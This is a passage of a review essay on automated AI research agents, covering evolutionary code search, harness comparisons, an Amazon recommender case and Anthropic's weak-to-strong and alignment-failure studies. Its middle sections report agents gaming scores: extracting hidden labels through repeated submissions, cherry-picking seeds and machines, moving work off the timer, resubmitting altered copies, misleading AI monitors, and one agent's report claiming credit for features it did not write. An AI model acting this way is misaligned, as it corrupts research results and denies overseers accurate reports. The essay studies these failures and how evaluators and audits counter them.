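This result partly follows from the setup, because runs that start from the same population can only finish with high scores by improving. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which some of the candidates came from a model that was worse at refining but had similar unaided skill. As that model's share of the candidates grew, final scores fell steadily on the route and bin-packing tasks and less consistently on prompt writing. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause, because swapping models changes more than the ability to refine. The models were also old ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

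This is consistent with the earlier point that a strong evaluator makes variety valuable. The σ in the gain formula is the spread of the candidates' *values*, whereas novelty measures compare their wording, structure or behaviour, so programs can be very different by those measures and still be equally poor.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines the edits made during these searches. Its dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 searches of 100 iterations each, run with four harnesses and five models on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. A language model labelled every edit by type. Changes to numerical settings were the most common. Edits that altered the program's structure or made it more efficient were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.6 times those of other edits.

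The chain of edits from the starting program to the best one was short, typically six steps in mathematics and four in programming. Nearly all of the 100 iterations went into branches that did not lead to the best program. Most guesses are expected to fail in this kind of search, but many of these were also repeats. Pelleriti and colleagues found that in the median search, about 30% of added lines of code were identical to a line deleted earlier in the same lineage. The deleted line typically came back after five iterations.

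The 30% figure probably overstates the waste, because undoing a bad edit also restores deleted lines. The share rose during 118 of the 121 searches, but some rise is inevitable as deleted lines accumulate. Still, autoresearch and similar systems give the agent a record of past attempts so that it won't repeat them, and these searches contained a lot of repetition despite the existing safeguards.

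Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the later progress in the mathematics searches was just tuning. They took 36 programs from the middle of searches and let a conventional optimiser adjust their numerical settings, with 24 evaluations each. This improved 22 of them. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the best from the full search, 13 were at least as good. In one geometry problem, the search reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from partway through the same search gave 0.886. The language model had already written a program capable of the higher score but had not found the right numbers for it.

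### Comparing harnesses

Developers usually present a new harness with a comparison in which it beats older ones. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons use too few runs, commonly three per harness, to separate a better method from a lucky one.

Their own study used more than 3.1 million calls to language models. The baseline was hill-climbing, as in autoresearch, but with several variants of the best program in each round. They ran it 30 to 100 times for each of 12 combinations of a model and a mathematical problem, which gave them a good estimate of how much its results vary by chance. They then ran 30 harnesses five times each on the same combinations, with the same number of calls.

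To judge a harness on one combination, they took the best score from its five runs and asked how often the best of five baseline runs would be at least as high:

p = share of random sets of five baseline runs whose best score ≥ the harness's best score.

They estimated p from 100,000 random sets. A small p means that the baseline would rarely do so well by luck alone. They also tested whether a harness beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 combinations more often than expected by chance.

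The top harness in this second test differed only slightly from the baseline: 20% of the time it started from a random earlier program instead of the best one. Its p-value was 0.023, but among 30 harnesses no better than the baseline, one or two should fall below 0.05 by luck. After a standard correction for this, the p-value was 0.68. The full version of OpenEvolve, a popular open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve, came last. Its added machinery, such as separate populations that occasionally exchange programs, helped on one combination and often hurt on the others.

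The study can't rule out that some harnesses are better than others, because five runs can miss a moderate difference, the problems were all mathematical, and the largest model had 120 billion parameters. But it means that a published advantage based on three runs deserves little trust. The same caution applies to the finding that two of three models levelled off early, since Si and colleagues show one search per model on each task.

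Gupta and colleagues suggest choosing the harness during the search. Their best scheme starts 12 runs with various harnesses, then keeps the best five after a quarter of a run's budget, the best two after half and the best one after three quarters. The scheme uses the same total budget as five complete runs. It scored 85.75% on average, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline and 82.49% for five runs of a harness picked at random. Nearly two thirds of its lead over the baseline came from one combination, the smallest model on a problem about triangles, where the score rose from 24.5% to 35.1%. On the same problem with the next smallest model, the scheme did worse than the baseline.

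Pruning can work because early scores predict final ones. At the halfway point, the rank correlation with the final score was above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations. Some of this correlation is automatic, since the best score so far can never fall. Sakarvadia and colleagues also found that early scores tend to predict final ones, but they responded by improving the start of the search. Candidates became more alike as their searches went on. Rejecting near-duplicates kept the candidates more varied but did not reliably raise the scores. Spending the first part of the budget on independent attempts, then starting the evolutionary search from the best of them, improved three established harnesses by 2% to 21%. Si and colleagues' search already began this way.

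### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Most of these tasks take minutes to score. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of applying Karpathy's method to Amazon's book recommendations, where a single experiment could take most of a day. The team ran more than 220 experiments on two systems.

The more compute-intensive system learns to place each book near others that the same customers buy. Its score is the share of cases in which a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of manual work. An agent that could change only settings and architecture reached 3.73%, and one that could rewrite the whole training program reached 4.17% before it stopped improving. The team then added a second agent to repair faulty code before each run, and the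 score rose to 5.48%.

The search stalled there again, with the agent spending five iterations on different ways of combining the same compressed data about each book. The team had also added a critic, a third agent that steps in only when the best score has improved by less than 8% over five iterations. The critic wrote that the problem was how the program represented its inputs, and told the researcher agent to describe each book by the books that people bought with it. The score rose to 5.98% within three iterations and eventually to 6.90%.

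The headline improvement, 1.82 times the manual result, is for the most favourable of 11 evaluation dates. The average over all the dates was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the manual result. Both are offline measurements on past purchases, and Chandran and colleagues have not yet reported any effect on customers. *RecEvolve* (2026), which describes a similar system for another recommender, does claim improvements in live traffic. The stages also ran in sequence, so each new agent could build on all the earlier discoveries, and there was no parallel run without the critic for comparison.

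The cheaper system sorts books into a hierarchy of groups, and its experiments cost about 1/760 as much. A single agent raised the score from 0.348 to 0.691 by itself, largely by changing the architecture. People redirected the work in each of the next three phases, and the best scores were 0.692, 0.633 and 0.735. The agent tended to repeat itself. It tried training for 100 passes over the data at least six times, despite instructions that this had failed and should not be tried again.

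Chandran and colleagues conclude that agents optimise well within an approach but need someone or something else to change it. Their paper contains an exception. While working on an unrelated change to the expensive system, the agent noticed that 83% of the books had no position because the purchase data didn't link them to any other book. Without being asked, it worked out positions for them from their text descriptions. It could notice the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

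### Why the gains level off

A long flat stretch is normal even when nothing has gone wrong. If a proposer draws independent candidates from a fixed distribution, the nth candidate is the best so far with probability 1/n. The chance that the second 400 of 800 candidates bring no improvement at all is therefore

(400/401) × (401/402) × … × (799/800) = 400/800 = 50%.

An evolutionary search should do better than this, since it learns from its results. When its scores level off, the feedback has stopped helping, but the model may still be capable of better ideas.

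A search can plateau even when better solutions exist. For pre-training, recipes nine times faster existed, and for the geometry problem in EvoTrace, the search could have reached the better solution by changing some numbers in a program it already had. The post-training task may have had no room left for improvement, since the search stopped at about the level of the best student.

The choice of model affects the search. With the harness held fixed, Zhang and colleagues saw very different searches from models of similar unaided skill. In Si and colleagues' experiments, only the strongest of three models, all since replaced by newer ones, improved throughout. The harness matters too, because a model's proposals depend on the information it is given. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' experiments, a better starting population raised the final scores with the same model. The Amazon case is harder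 to interpret. A two-to-five-sentence message restarted a stalled search, which suggests that the researcher agent lacked direction rather than ability. But the critic that wrote the message ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the researcher ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the stall may still have been a limit of the weaker model.

These plateaus look like limits of particular combinations of model and harness rather than of search itself, since most of them moved when someone changed the model, the starting point or the direction. This does not show that gains can continue indefinitely, because the new searches also levelled off or ended too soon to tell. Ten rounds, 100 iterations or twelve weeks is short compared with the history of most research problems. A more decisive experiment would continue a stalled search many times from the same point, varying the model and the harness separately.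 Much of the material for this already exists, because Pelleriti and colleagues have published the programs and prompts from their 121 searches in rerunnable form.

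## When the score and the research goal differ

A search can keep raising its score without making progress on the researcher's problem. The winning candidate may have had a lucky run, as when autoresearch accepted changes of random seed. It may use a *shortcut*, which raises the score without doing the work the score was meant to measure. Some early candidates in Si and colleagues' search did this by letting a model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. Or the gain may have *narrow validity*, meaning it is real in the test setting but disappears with other data or a larger model.

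These errors add up. Let S be a candidate's score, T what it really achieves in the test setting, and V what it achieves where the researcher wants to use it, all on the same scale. If h is the part of the score that comes from shortcuts and ε is luck, then S = T + h + ε, and the score overstates the candidate's value by

S − V = ε + h + (T − V).

Running the candidate again gives a new ε but the same h. To find h, someone usually has to examine how the candidate got its score. Measuring T − V requires a test in a new setting.

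### Goodhart's law

A search selects candidates with high values of S, so it favours those whose scores are inflated by error as well as those that are good. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The winner's score then overstates its value by 3.24 standard deviations of the noise on average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. More candidates also mean more chances to hit a flaw in the evaluator, and a capable proposer can look for flaws deliberately. Narrow validity becomes a bigger problem as the search gets longer, because each round keeps whatever suits the particular dataset and model being used.

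Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, applies to all three problems. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

A correlation between S and V describes a particular population of candidates, such as those a proposer ordinarily produces. Selecting candidates for high S creates a different population, where the correlation may not hold. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, since Kwa and colleagues' theorems include cases in which stricter selection helps without limit. Only experiments can show what happens in a given research system.

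### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

All three problems appeared in the study by Wen and colleagues, in which agents trained a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, so a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own workspace, and shared findings and code. The researchers removed the correct labels from these workspaces. An agent could send its predictions to a separate server any number of times, and the server returned the PGR as the score.

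Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 for computing and model use, or $22 an hour. Their task was somewhat different, because they were free to invent new methods while the researchers tuned existing ones.

Some of the agents' methods came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.75, ranked the training examples by how well the weak teacher's labels fitted the strong model's internal representation of the text, then trained the strong model on the best-fitting half. A label fits poorly if examples that the strong model represents similarly have the opposite label. The method used no ground-truth labels, so it was a legitimate answer to the problem.

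### Keeping the agents' ideas apart

Nine copies of the same model can easily end up with the same idea. To measure this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families of method and computed the entropy of the mix,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of agents working on family k. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.2 bits, and nine in one family give zero.

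The researchers gave one team of nine agents no direction. The agents soon converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team still scored almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Each agent in the other team received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or reweighting the training data. That team's ideas stayed varied, and it improved faster and finished with a higher score. Luck may account for part of the difference, since there was only one team of each kind.

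More detailed guidance made results worse in the development runs. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, a large share of them involved self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than without one. The workflow led them into full training runs, whereas agents without one first tested the premise with a small experiment.

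### What lay behind the 0.97

The researchers searched on the chat task because the agents found too many shortcuts in the other two tasks, which were to judge whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, agents judged the programs by running them against tests of their own. They also grouped programs by the language model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. These shortcuts bypass the weak teacher, so they don't help with supervising a stronger model.

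Other tricks exploited the scoring server. An agent can submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and if the PGR rises, the new answer is the correct label. Agents used this to extract the labels of the five test examples they were least sure about. In an extreme case of seed selection, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation.

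Limiting submissions barely helped. The tricks stopped only with a limit of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours, which is too few to guide a search. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same tricks reappeared. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic reports that the team caught and disqualified the shortcuts in mathematics and coding. Even so, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 probably includes some luck.

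The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to the mathematics and coding tasks to test how well they transferred, adjusting only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code. A PGR of 0.94 on a new task is hard to attribute to luck or a quirk of the chat data, so the better method looks like a real discovery, though it works much better in some settings than others.

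In a trial at production scale, Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using data on which chat replies people found helpful. It gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 in the search, so the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97. The tested method estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and corrects the label using the larger model's own preferences, which were too weak in the production data to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these preferences badly, because they tried only a forced choice between two letters.

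### The CIFAR speedrun

A 2026 speedrun test makes it easier to separate real gains from false ones. The task was to train a network as fast as possible, on one A100 GPU, to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset with 94% accuracy. The record was 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

Opus and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. Starting from an older solution, they improved it by about 23%, mostly by shortening a training schedule that the testers had padded. Fable improved on the record by 22% according to the automatic timing, but part of this gain came from *specification gaming*, which means meeting a task's literal requirements while missing its purpose.

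Fable's best attempt did contain a good idea. It trained on images shrunk to 24×24 pixels, then on 28×28, and only then on the full 32×32, which made the early steps cheaper. This is a common technique for larger image datasets, but the published CIFAR records had not used it. The testers separated the resulting gain from the gaming:

| Version of Fable's best attempt | Training time |
|---|---|
| Record at the start | 1.978 s |
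| Legitimate changes only | 1.828 s |
| With preparation moved off the clock | 1.766 s |
| With slower machines filtered out as well | 1.726 s |

The legitimate improvement is 7.6%, measured over 200 repeats. Moving preparation outside the timed period is a shortcut, and searching for a fast machine is deliberately seeking a lucky result. Fable also added an untimed 60-second pause before each run to let the GPU cool, which saved about 0.009 seconds.

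Fable often turned to these tricks late. In its best attempt, it declared the work complete with half its budget left, then came up with the cooling pause after an automatic message instructing it to keep improving the score. Two other attempts followed the same pattern. In one, Fable began about 60 rounds of hunting for faster machines, and in the other it switched to two GPUs. An agent that must keep raising its score after running out of real improvements can do little except exploit the evaluator.

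### The follow-up on alignment failures

In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic's researchers made the score harder to exploit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (obeying harmful requests in disguise). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

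On each benchmark, a method's result c is the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect one that it closes. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over k benchmarks, usually three to five:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

A method that closes 81% of the distance on one benchmark and 1% on another scores 9%, whereas an ordinary average would give 41%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so a method can't win by exploiting a single benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

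For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they reduced misbehaviour under Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke another.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures they worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. On deception, the best method closed 82% of the distance, and Anthropic puts the human figure at 20%. But the humans had up to eight hours per idea and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figures come from the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

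Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal, because agents that searched on only one could, even without cheating, produce gains that did not carry over to others. One team searched on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a document contains hostile instructions to the model reading it. Its best method closed 71% of the distance on that benchmark, but only 2% and −12% on two related benchmarks not used in the search. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks each improved on the one benchmark they searched on, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

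Even with several benchmarks, the top-ranked method did little better than one from the middle of the ranking. Petri's ratings run from 1 to 10, with higher numbers for worse behaviour. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the mid-ranked one. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the gains stop or only get smaller.

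The follow-up also gives some reason to doubt that assigning different directions helps. For jailbreaks, the researchers compared teams whose agents started from five different human ideas with teams that started from one idea or none, with seven teams of each kind. The five-idea teams began with more varied proposals, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and their final scores were no higher. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the follow-up started agents from detailed proposals instead of vague directions and used a different model and problem.

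An early trial on a production-grade model went better than the trial in the first study. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% for alignment under Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the agent in this trial used the Petri score to guide its search, so the 65% is not an independent test.

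### Remedies and their costs

**Hidden test sets.** *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark of 29 machine learning tasks from the company Bespoke Labs, gives agents 24 hours and shows them only validation scores. Whenever an agent sets a new best validation score, the system also scores that submission on hidden data. In one example, the hidden score fell as the validation score rose. Models that submitted more often did not do better on the hidden data (correlation −0.26, from a small number of models).

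A test set stops being independent once someone uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues selected, from the leading methods for each failure, the one with the best hidden score for further testing. They therefore treat the hidden benchmark as validation data for that choice and Petri as the real test. Good replacements are scarce because a hidden benchmark has to provoke the same failure in a new setting. For some failures the team could not find one and split an existing benchmark in two.

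Testing on hidden data also fails to expose a shortcut that works on that data. In the weak-to-strong study, methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data still did well on test problems that the researchers had deliberately made different.

**Repeated validation.** Averaging k new runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k, and runs made after the winner is chosen don't include the luck that helped it win. The CIFAR testers could repeat runs quickly because each took two seconds. In Amazon's book-recommendation system, where one experiment took 9 to 19 hours, five repeats in a row would take two to four days, so a search like that has time to repeat runs only for its finalists.

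Repeated runs help only if the agent can't choose which ones count. In the follow-up study, 26 of the 39 methods that the monitors flagged for cheating were unchanged models resubmitted to try to get a better score by chance. The CIFAR scoring guarded against this by pooling all runs of identical code. In one attempt, Fable got around the rule by submitting slightly altered copies, which it called "lottery tickets".

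**Frozen evaluation code.** If an agent can't edit the evaluator, it can't simply award itself a high score, but it can still find bad solutions that score well. Chandran and colleagues let Amazon's agents read the evaluator but not change it. Their cheaper system sorted books into a three-level hierarchy, and its score was

0.5 × L₁ + 0.3 × L₂ + 0.2 × L₃,

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ measure how similar the books within a group are at each level. The agent found that making more and smaller groups raised the score. At the deepest levels, groups shrank to single books and the hierarchy became unusable. The team restricted the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of the team's criteria at once. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the criteria themselves conflict.

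Faults in a frozen evaluator also remain until a person fixes them. In one of Amazon's runs, the evaluator could not process larger outputs within its ten-minute limit, and 11 experiments in a row failed before anyone intervened.

A pass-or-fail check can let some damage through. In the follow-up study, the check on general abilities could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed the check. Drops in all ten are unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting smaller drops would take more test questions for every candidate.

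Stricter checks can also rule out the highest scores. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best permitted method scored 21.6. Another method scored 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, combined 42 scoring rules, written by language models, to rank programs that solve a kind of logic puzzle. Rules that tended to agree with the others got more weight. Combining rules makes any one of them harder to exploit, but the authors recognise that a majority of similar rules can share the same mistake. A single rule supplied by an expert led to programs that could solve puzzles with 2,560 variables in one run but only 640 in another, while the combined score reached 1,280 and 1,810.

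**Audits.** Someone can also inspect how a candidate earned its score. In the follow-up study, one AI monitor read each method's code before it ran, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. Monitors later reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged 39, or 2.4%. Only one of these had reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun. The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitors may have missed cases and the final reviewer was the same model as the agents. In eight of the 39 cases, the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer.

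*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This is Goodhart's law applied to human review. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each shortcut, an agent that tries 20 unrelated ones has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. The paper also argues that AI systems with shared weights and training may make related errors.

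Human audits are still practical for work of this kind. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent devising them, though they expect auditing to get harder if searches reward only results. But auditors can't rely on the agent's own account. In one CIFAR attempt, Fable's final report listed several features of its starting program as its own contributions.

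## Can search make progress without a strong criterion?

In all of these searches, an experiment or an exact calculation scored the candidates. Many research questions have no such score, and for many others the experiment costs too much to run on every idea. A sceptic could argue that automated search will therefore achieve little outside a few well-measured areas:

1. Good ideas are rare among those a proposer generates.
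2. Selection finds them only to the extent that its signal correlates with value.
3. Without experiments, the available signals, such as ratings and measures of novelty, correlate only weakly with value.
4. A search without a strong criterion therefore gains little, however many ideas it generates.

The conclusion follows if the selection-gain formula roughly fits the candidates, though the premises need some qualification. With a correlation of 0.1, choosing among 10,000 candidates gains less than 0.4 standard deviations.

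Good ideas become rarer as the baseline improves. Only about 3% of the changes in Karpathy's run helped, but he had already worked on that code by hand. Before starting their search, Si and colleagues drew 50 independent ideas from each of several models and tested them all. The best of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas raised accuracy on the post-training task from 48.0% to 60.4%. Even ideas from Qwen3-235B, an open model, beat the baseline on both tasks when GPT-5 wrote the code. These baselines were easy to beat, as the much faster human speedrun record shows. Here too, the researchers needed experiments to tell which of the 50 ideas to keep.

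When a search tries to pick the most valuable candidate, it is almost a matter of arithmetic that its success depends on how well its selection signal correlates with value. This doesn't rule out reaching the goal by selecting for something else, such as variety. The claim that signals are weak without experiments is empirical, and the evidence has changed quickly since 2025.

### What a trained model inherits

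A language model's ideas may be good even without selection, because they are not random guesses. The psychologist Donald Campbell's theory of knowledge allows for this. His *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) argues that every real increase in knowledge, in both biological evolution and scientific discovery, needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting among the variants, and a way of preserving the selected ones. The variation is "blind" in that the variants are produced without prior knowledge of which will succeed. It need not be random, and some variants may be much more likely than others.

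People don't solve problems by trying everything. Campbell argued that their shortcuts are products of earlier selection. An animal with good eyes can avoid a cliff without stepping off it, but its eyes evolved through a long process in which many animals did worse. Campbell later called such substitutes for direct trial *vicarious selectors*. When thinkers go beyond what they already know, their guesses are blind again.

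A language model fits this account well. Researchers publish methods that worked more often than methods that failed, and other people then copy, teach and build on the better ones. A model trained on this literature therefore learns from the results of that selection. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully, whereas a random change to a program would nearly always break it.

This inheritance probably helps most on well-studied topics. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, examined 981 economics papers that AI agents had written for a project at the University of Zurich, along with 41 human papers from leading journals. A language model compared the papers in pairs to give each an Elo rating. Zampa measured how crowded each paper's topic was by comparing its abstract with about 1.7 million others. AI papers on more crowded topics had higher ratings, but the human papers showed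 no such pattern. The model may be biased toward familiar topics. Zampa thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because the bias should then have helped the human papers too, but 41 papers are too few to be sure. The human papers also had much higher ratings on average, 1743 against 1263, though journal editors had already selected them.

Some prior knowledge of this kind is indispensable. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, make the point precisely. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and let a problem be any function f that gives every candidate a score. A search algorithm tests candidates one at a time, may use all the scores so far to choose the next, and never tests the same one twice. For any two algorithms a and b, and any number of tests m,

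Σ P(sequence of scores | f, m, a) = Σ P(sequence of scores | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible function f. Averaged over all problems, then, the two algorithms do equally well. The reason is that averaging over all functions is the same as drawing each candidate's score independently at random. The scores already seen then carry no information about the others, so no rule for choosing the next candidate can help. Even an algorithm that always moves towards the worst-scoring neighbour does as well as hill-climbing.

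Search methods can beat guessing in practice despite the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems average over all possible functions, nearly all of which have no pattern, while in real research similar programs tend to get similar scores. The theorems do imply that a method can beat guessing only if it suits the problem, and a language model's training is one source of such a fit.

The theorems also don't support the sceptic's argument about weak criteria, because the algorithms in them receive exact scores. Even on a patternless problem, testing 1,000 candidates and keeping the best still helps, but building on earlier winners has no benefit. So even with exact scores, gains accumulate only if the proposer has some idea of which changes to a good candidate are likely to give another good one.

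The sceptic can accept all this and reply that inherited knowledge raises the average value of the candidates (μ in the gain formula) only once. If nothing selects among the model's ideas, its ten-thousandth idea is on average no better than its first. Training the model on its own untested ideas wouldn't help, because they contain no information about which ones work. A model can reason about an idea and reject it, but its judgement is then the selection signal, and further progress depends on how well that judgement predicts results.

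I think this reply is right about a single model working alone. The level rises when the next model learns from newer research, but only because other people or systems have run experiments in the meantime.

### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, they selected networks without considering how close the robot came to the exit.

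A natural score for this task is the distance between the robot's final position and the exit. In a *deceptive* maze, walking straight towards the exit leads to a dead end, and the correct route starts by moving away from the exit. A search that rewards closeness therefore discards a robot that has learned the first part of the correct route, because that robot finishes farther from the exit than one stuck in the dead end.

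Lehman and Stanley's *novelty search* rewarded robots for ending up in new places. The novelty of a robot with final position x was

novelty(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours), with k = 15,

where the neighbours came from the current population and an archive of earlier robots. A robot that finished where many others had finished scored low, and one that reached an unvisited corner scored high. The search stopped when a robot came close enough to the exit, but closeness had no effect on which robots reproduced.

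In a moderately deceptive maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average to find a solution, compared with 56,334 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In a harder maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness succeeded in only three, no better than selecting parents at random, which succeeded in four.

This is strong evidence that a search can reach a goal without rewarding progress towards it. It also shows that a plausible score can be worthless as a guide even without noise or cheating. The distance to the exit was exact, and no robot exploited it, but it didn't measure whether a robot had learned something that would be useful later.

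Novelty search still has a criterion. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by their final positions, which suits a task whose goal is to reach a position. Had they compared robots by the number of turns they made, the search would have collected many kinds of turning, but nothing would have directed it toward the exit. A researcher who wants novel ideas has to decide which differences count, and that takes some knowledge of the problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that in searches with language models, a candidate's distance from earlier candidates had almost no relation to the search's final score.

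Novelty search also relied heavily on the simulator, which showed exactly where each robot finished and used very little compute. The method removed the goal from the selection rule but still ran an experiment on every candidate. Successful runs in the hard maze needed 35,109 evaluations on average, which would take four months on one GPU at five minutes each, as in autoresearch. Measuring how much two descriptions of research ideas differ would take much less compute, but it would give no information about what happens when someone tries the ideas.

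Novelty search's success also depended on the maze's walls. A closed maze has a limited number of places where a robot can finish, so a search that keeps finding new ones will eventually come near the exit. Lehman and Stanley tested this by opening the outer wall, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in five of 100 runs, not significantly more than the two of 100 for rewarding closeness to the exit. The space of possible research ideas looks much more like the open maze, because there are unlimited ways for an idea to be new and useless.

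Research may also benefit from keeping candidates that score badly now but differ in ways that may matter eventually. Later *quality-diversity* methods do this by dividing candidates into kinds and keeping the best of each kind. They still depend on a useful score to choose the best.

### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

If experiments are too expensive, perhaps experts or language models can judge ideas instead. In a study of research on language models, experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas by human researchers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system in that study generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The system was therefore searching, with a language model's judgment as its criterion.

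In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one idea, 24 from the AI system and 19 from human experts. The researchers didn't know where the ideas came from. Each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the experiments and writing a short paper, and could adjust experimental details but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results blind. The table compares the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, and shows how well an idea's rating before the experiments correlated with its rating afterwards.

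| Rating | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas started ahead on all four measures but finished behind. With one average score per idea, their final deficit is too small to be statistically significant. However, their scores fell significantly further than the other group's on all four measures.

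The fall probably happened because reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work, which one of them called "pretty hard to predict". Once there were results, reviewers saw weak gains, missing comparisons and high computing requirements. Worse execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers found the two groups of projects equally faithful to the original ideas, and the code equally good. In six projects, all from the AI group, the researchers replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving these projects out didn't change the conclusions.

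For a search, the correlations matter more than the averages. Ratings that are too high by the same amount for every idea still rank the ideas correctly, but these ratings barely predicted how the ideas ranked in the final ratings. The figures are imprecise because the sample is small. With 24 AI ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.3. The final ratings are also opinions, and errors in them would pull the correlation towards zero. All the ideas were about prompting techniques, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Even so, the study gives no support for using expert enthusiasm as a selection signal.

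*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that the reliability of model judges varies greatly from task to task, and that model-written reviews of papers concentrate on technical validity and cover novelty less than expert reviews do.

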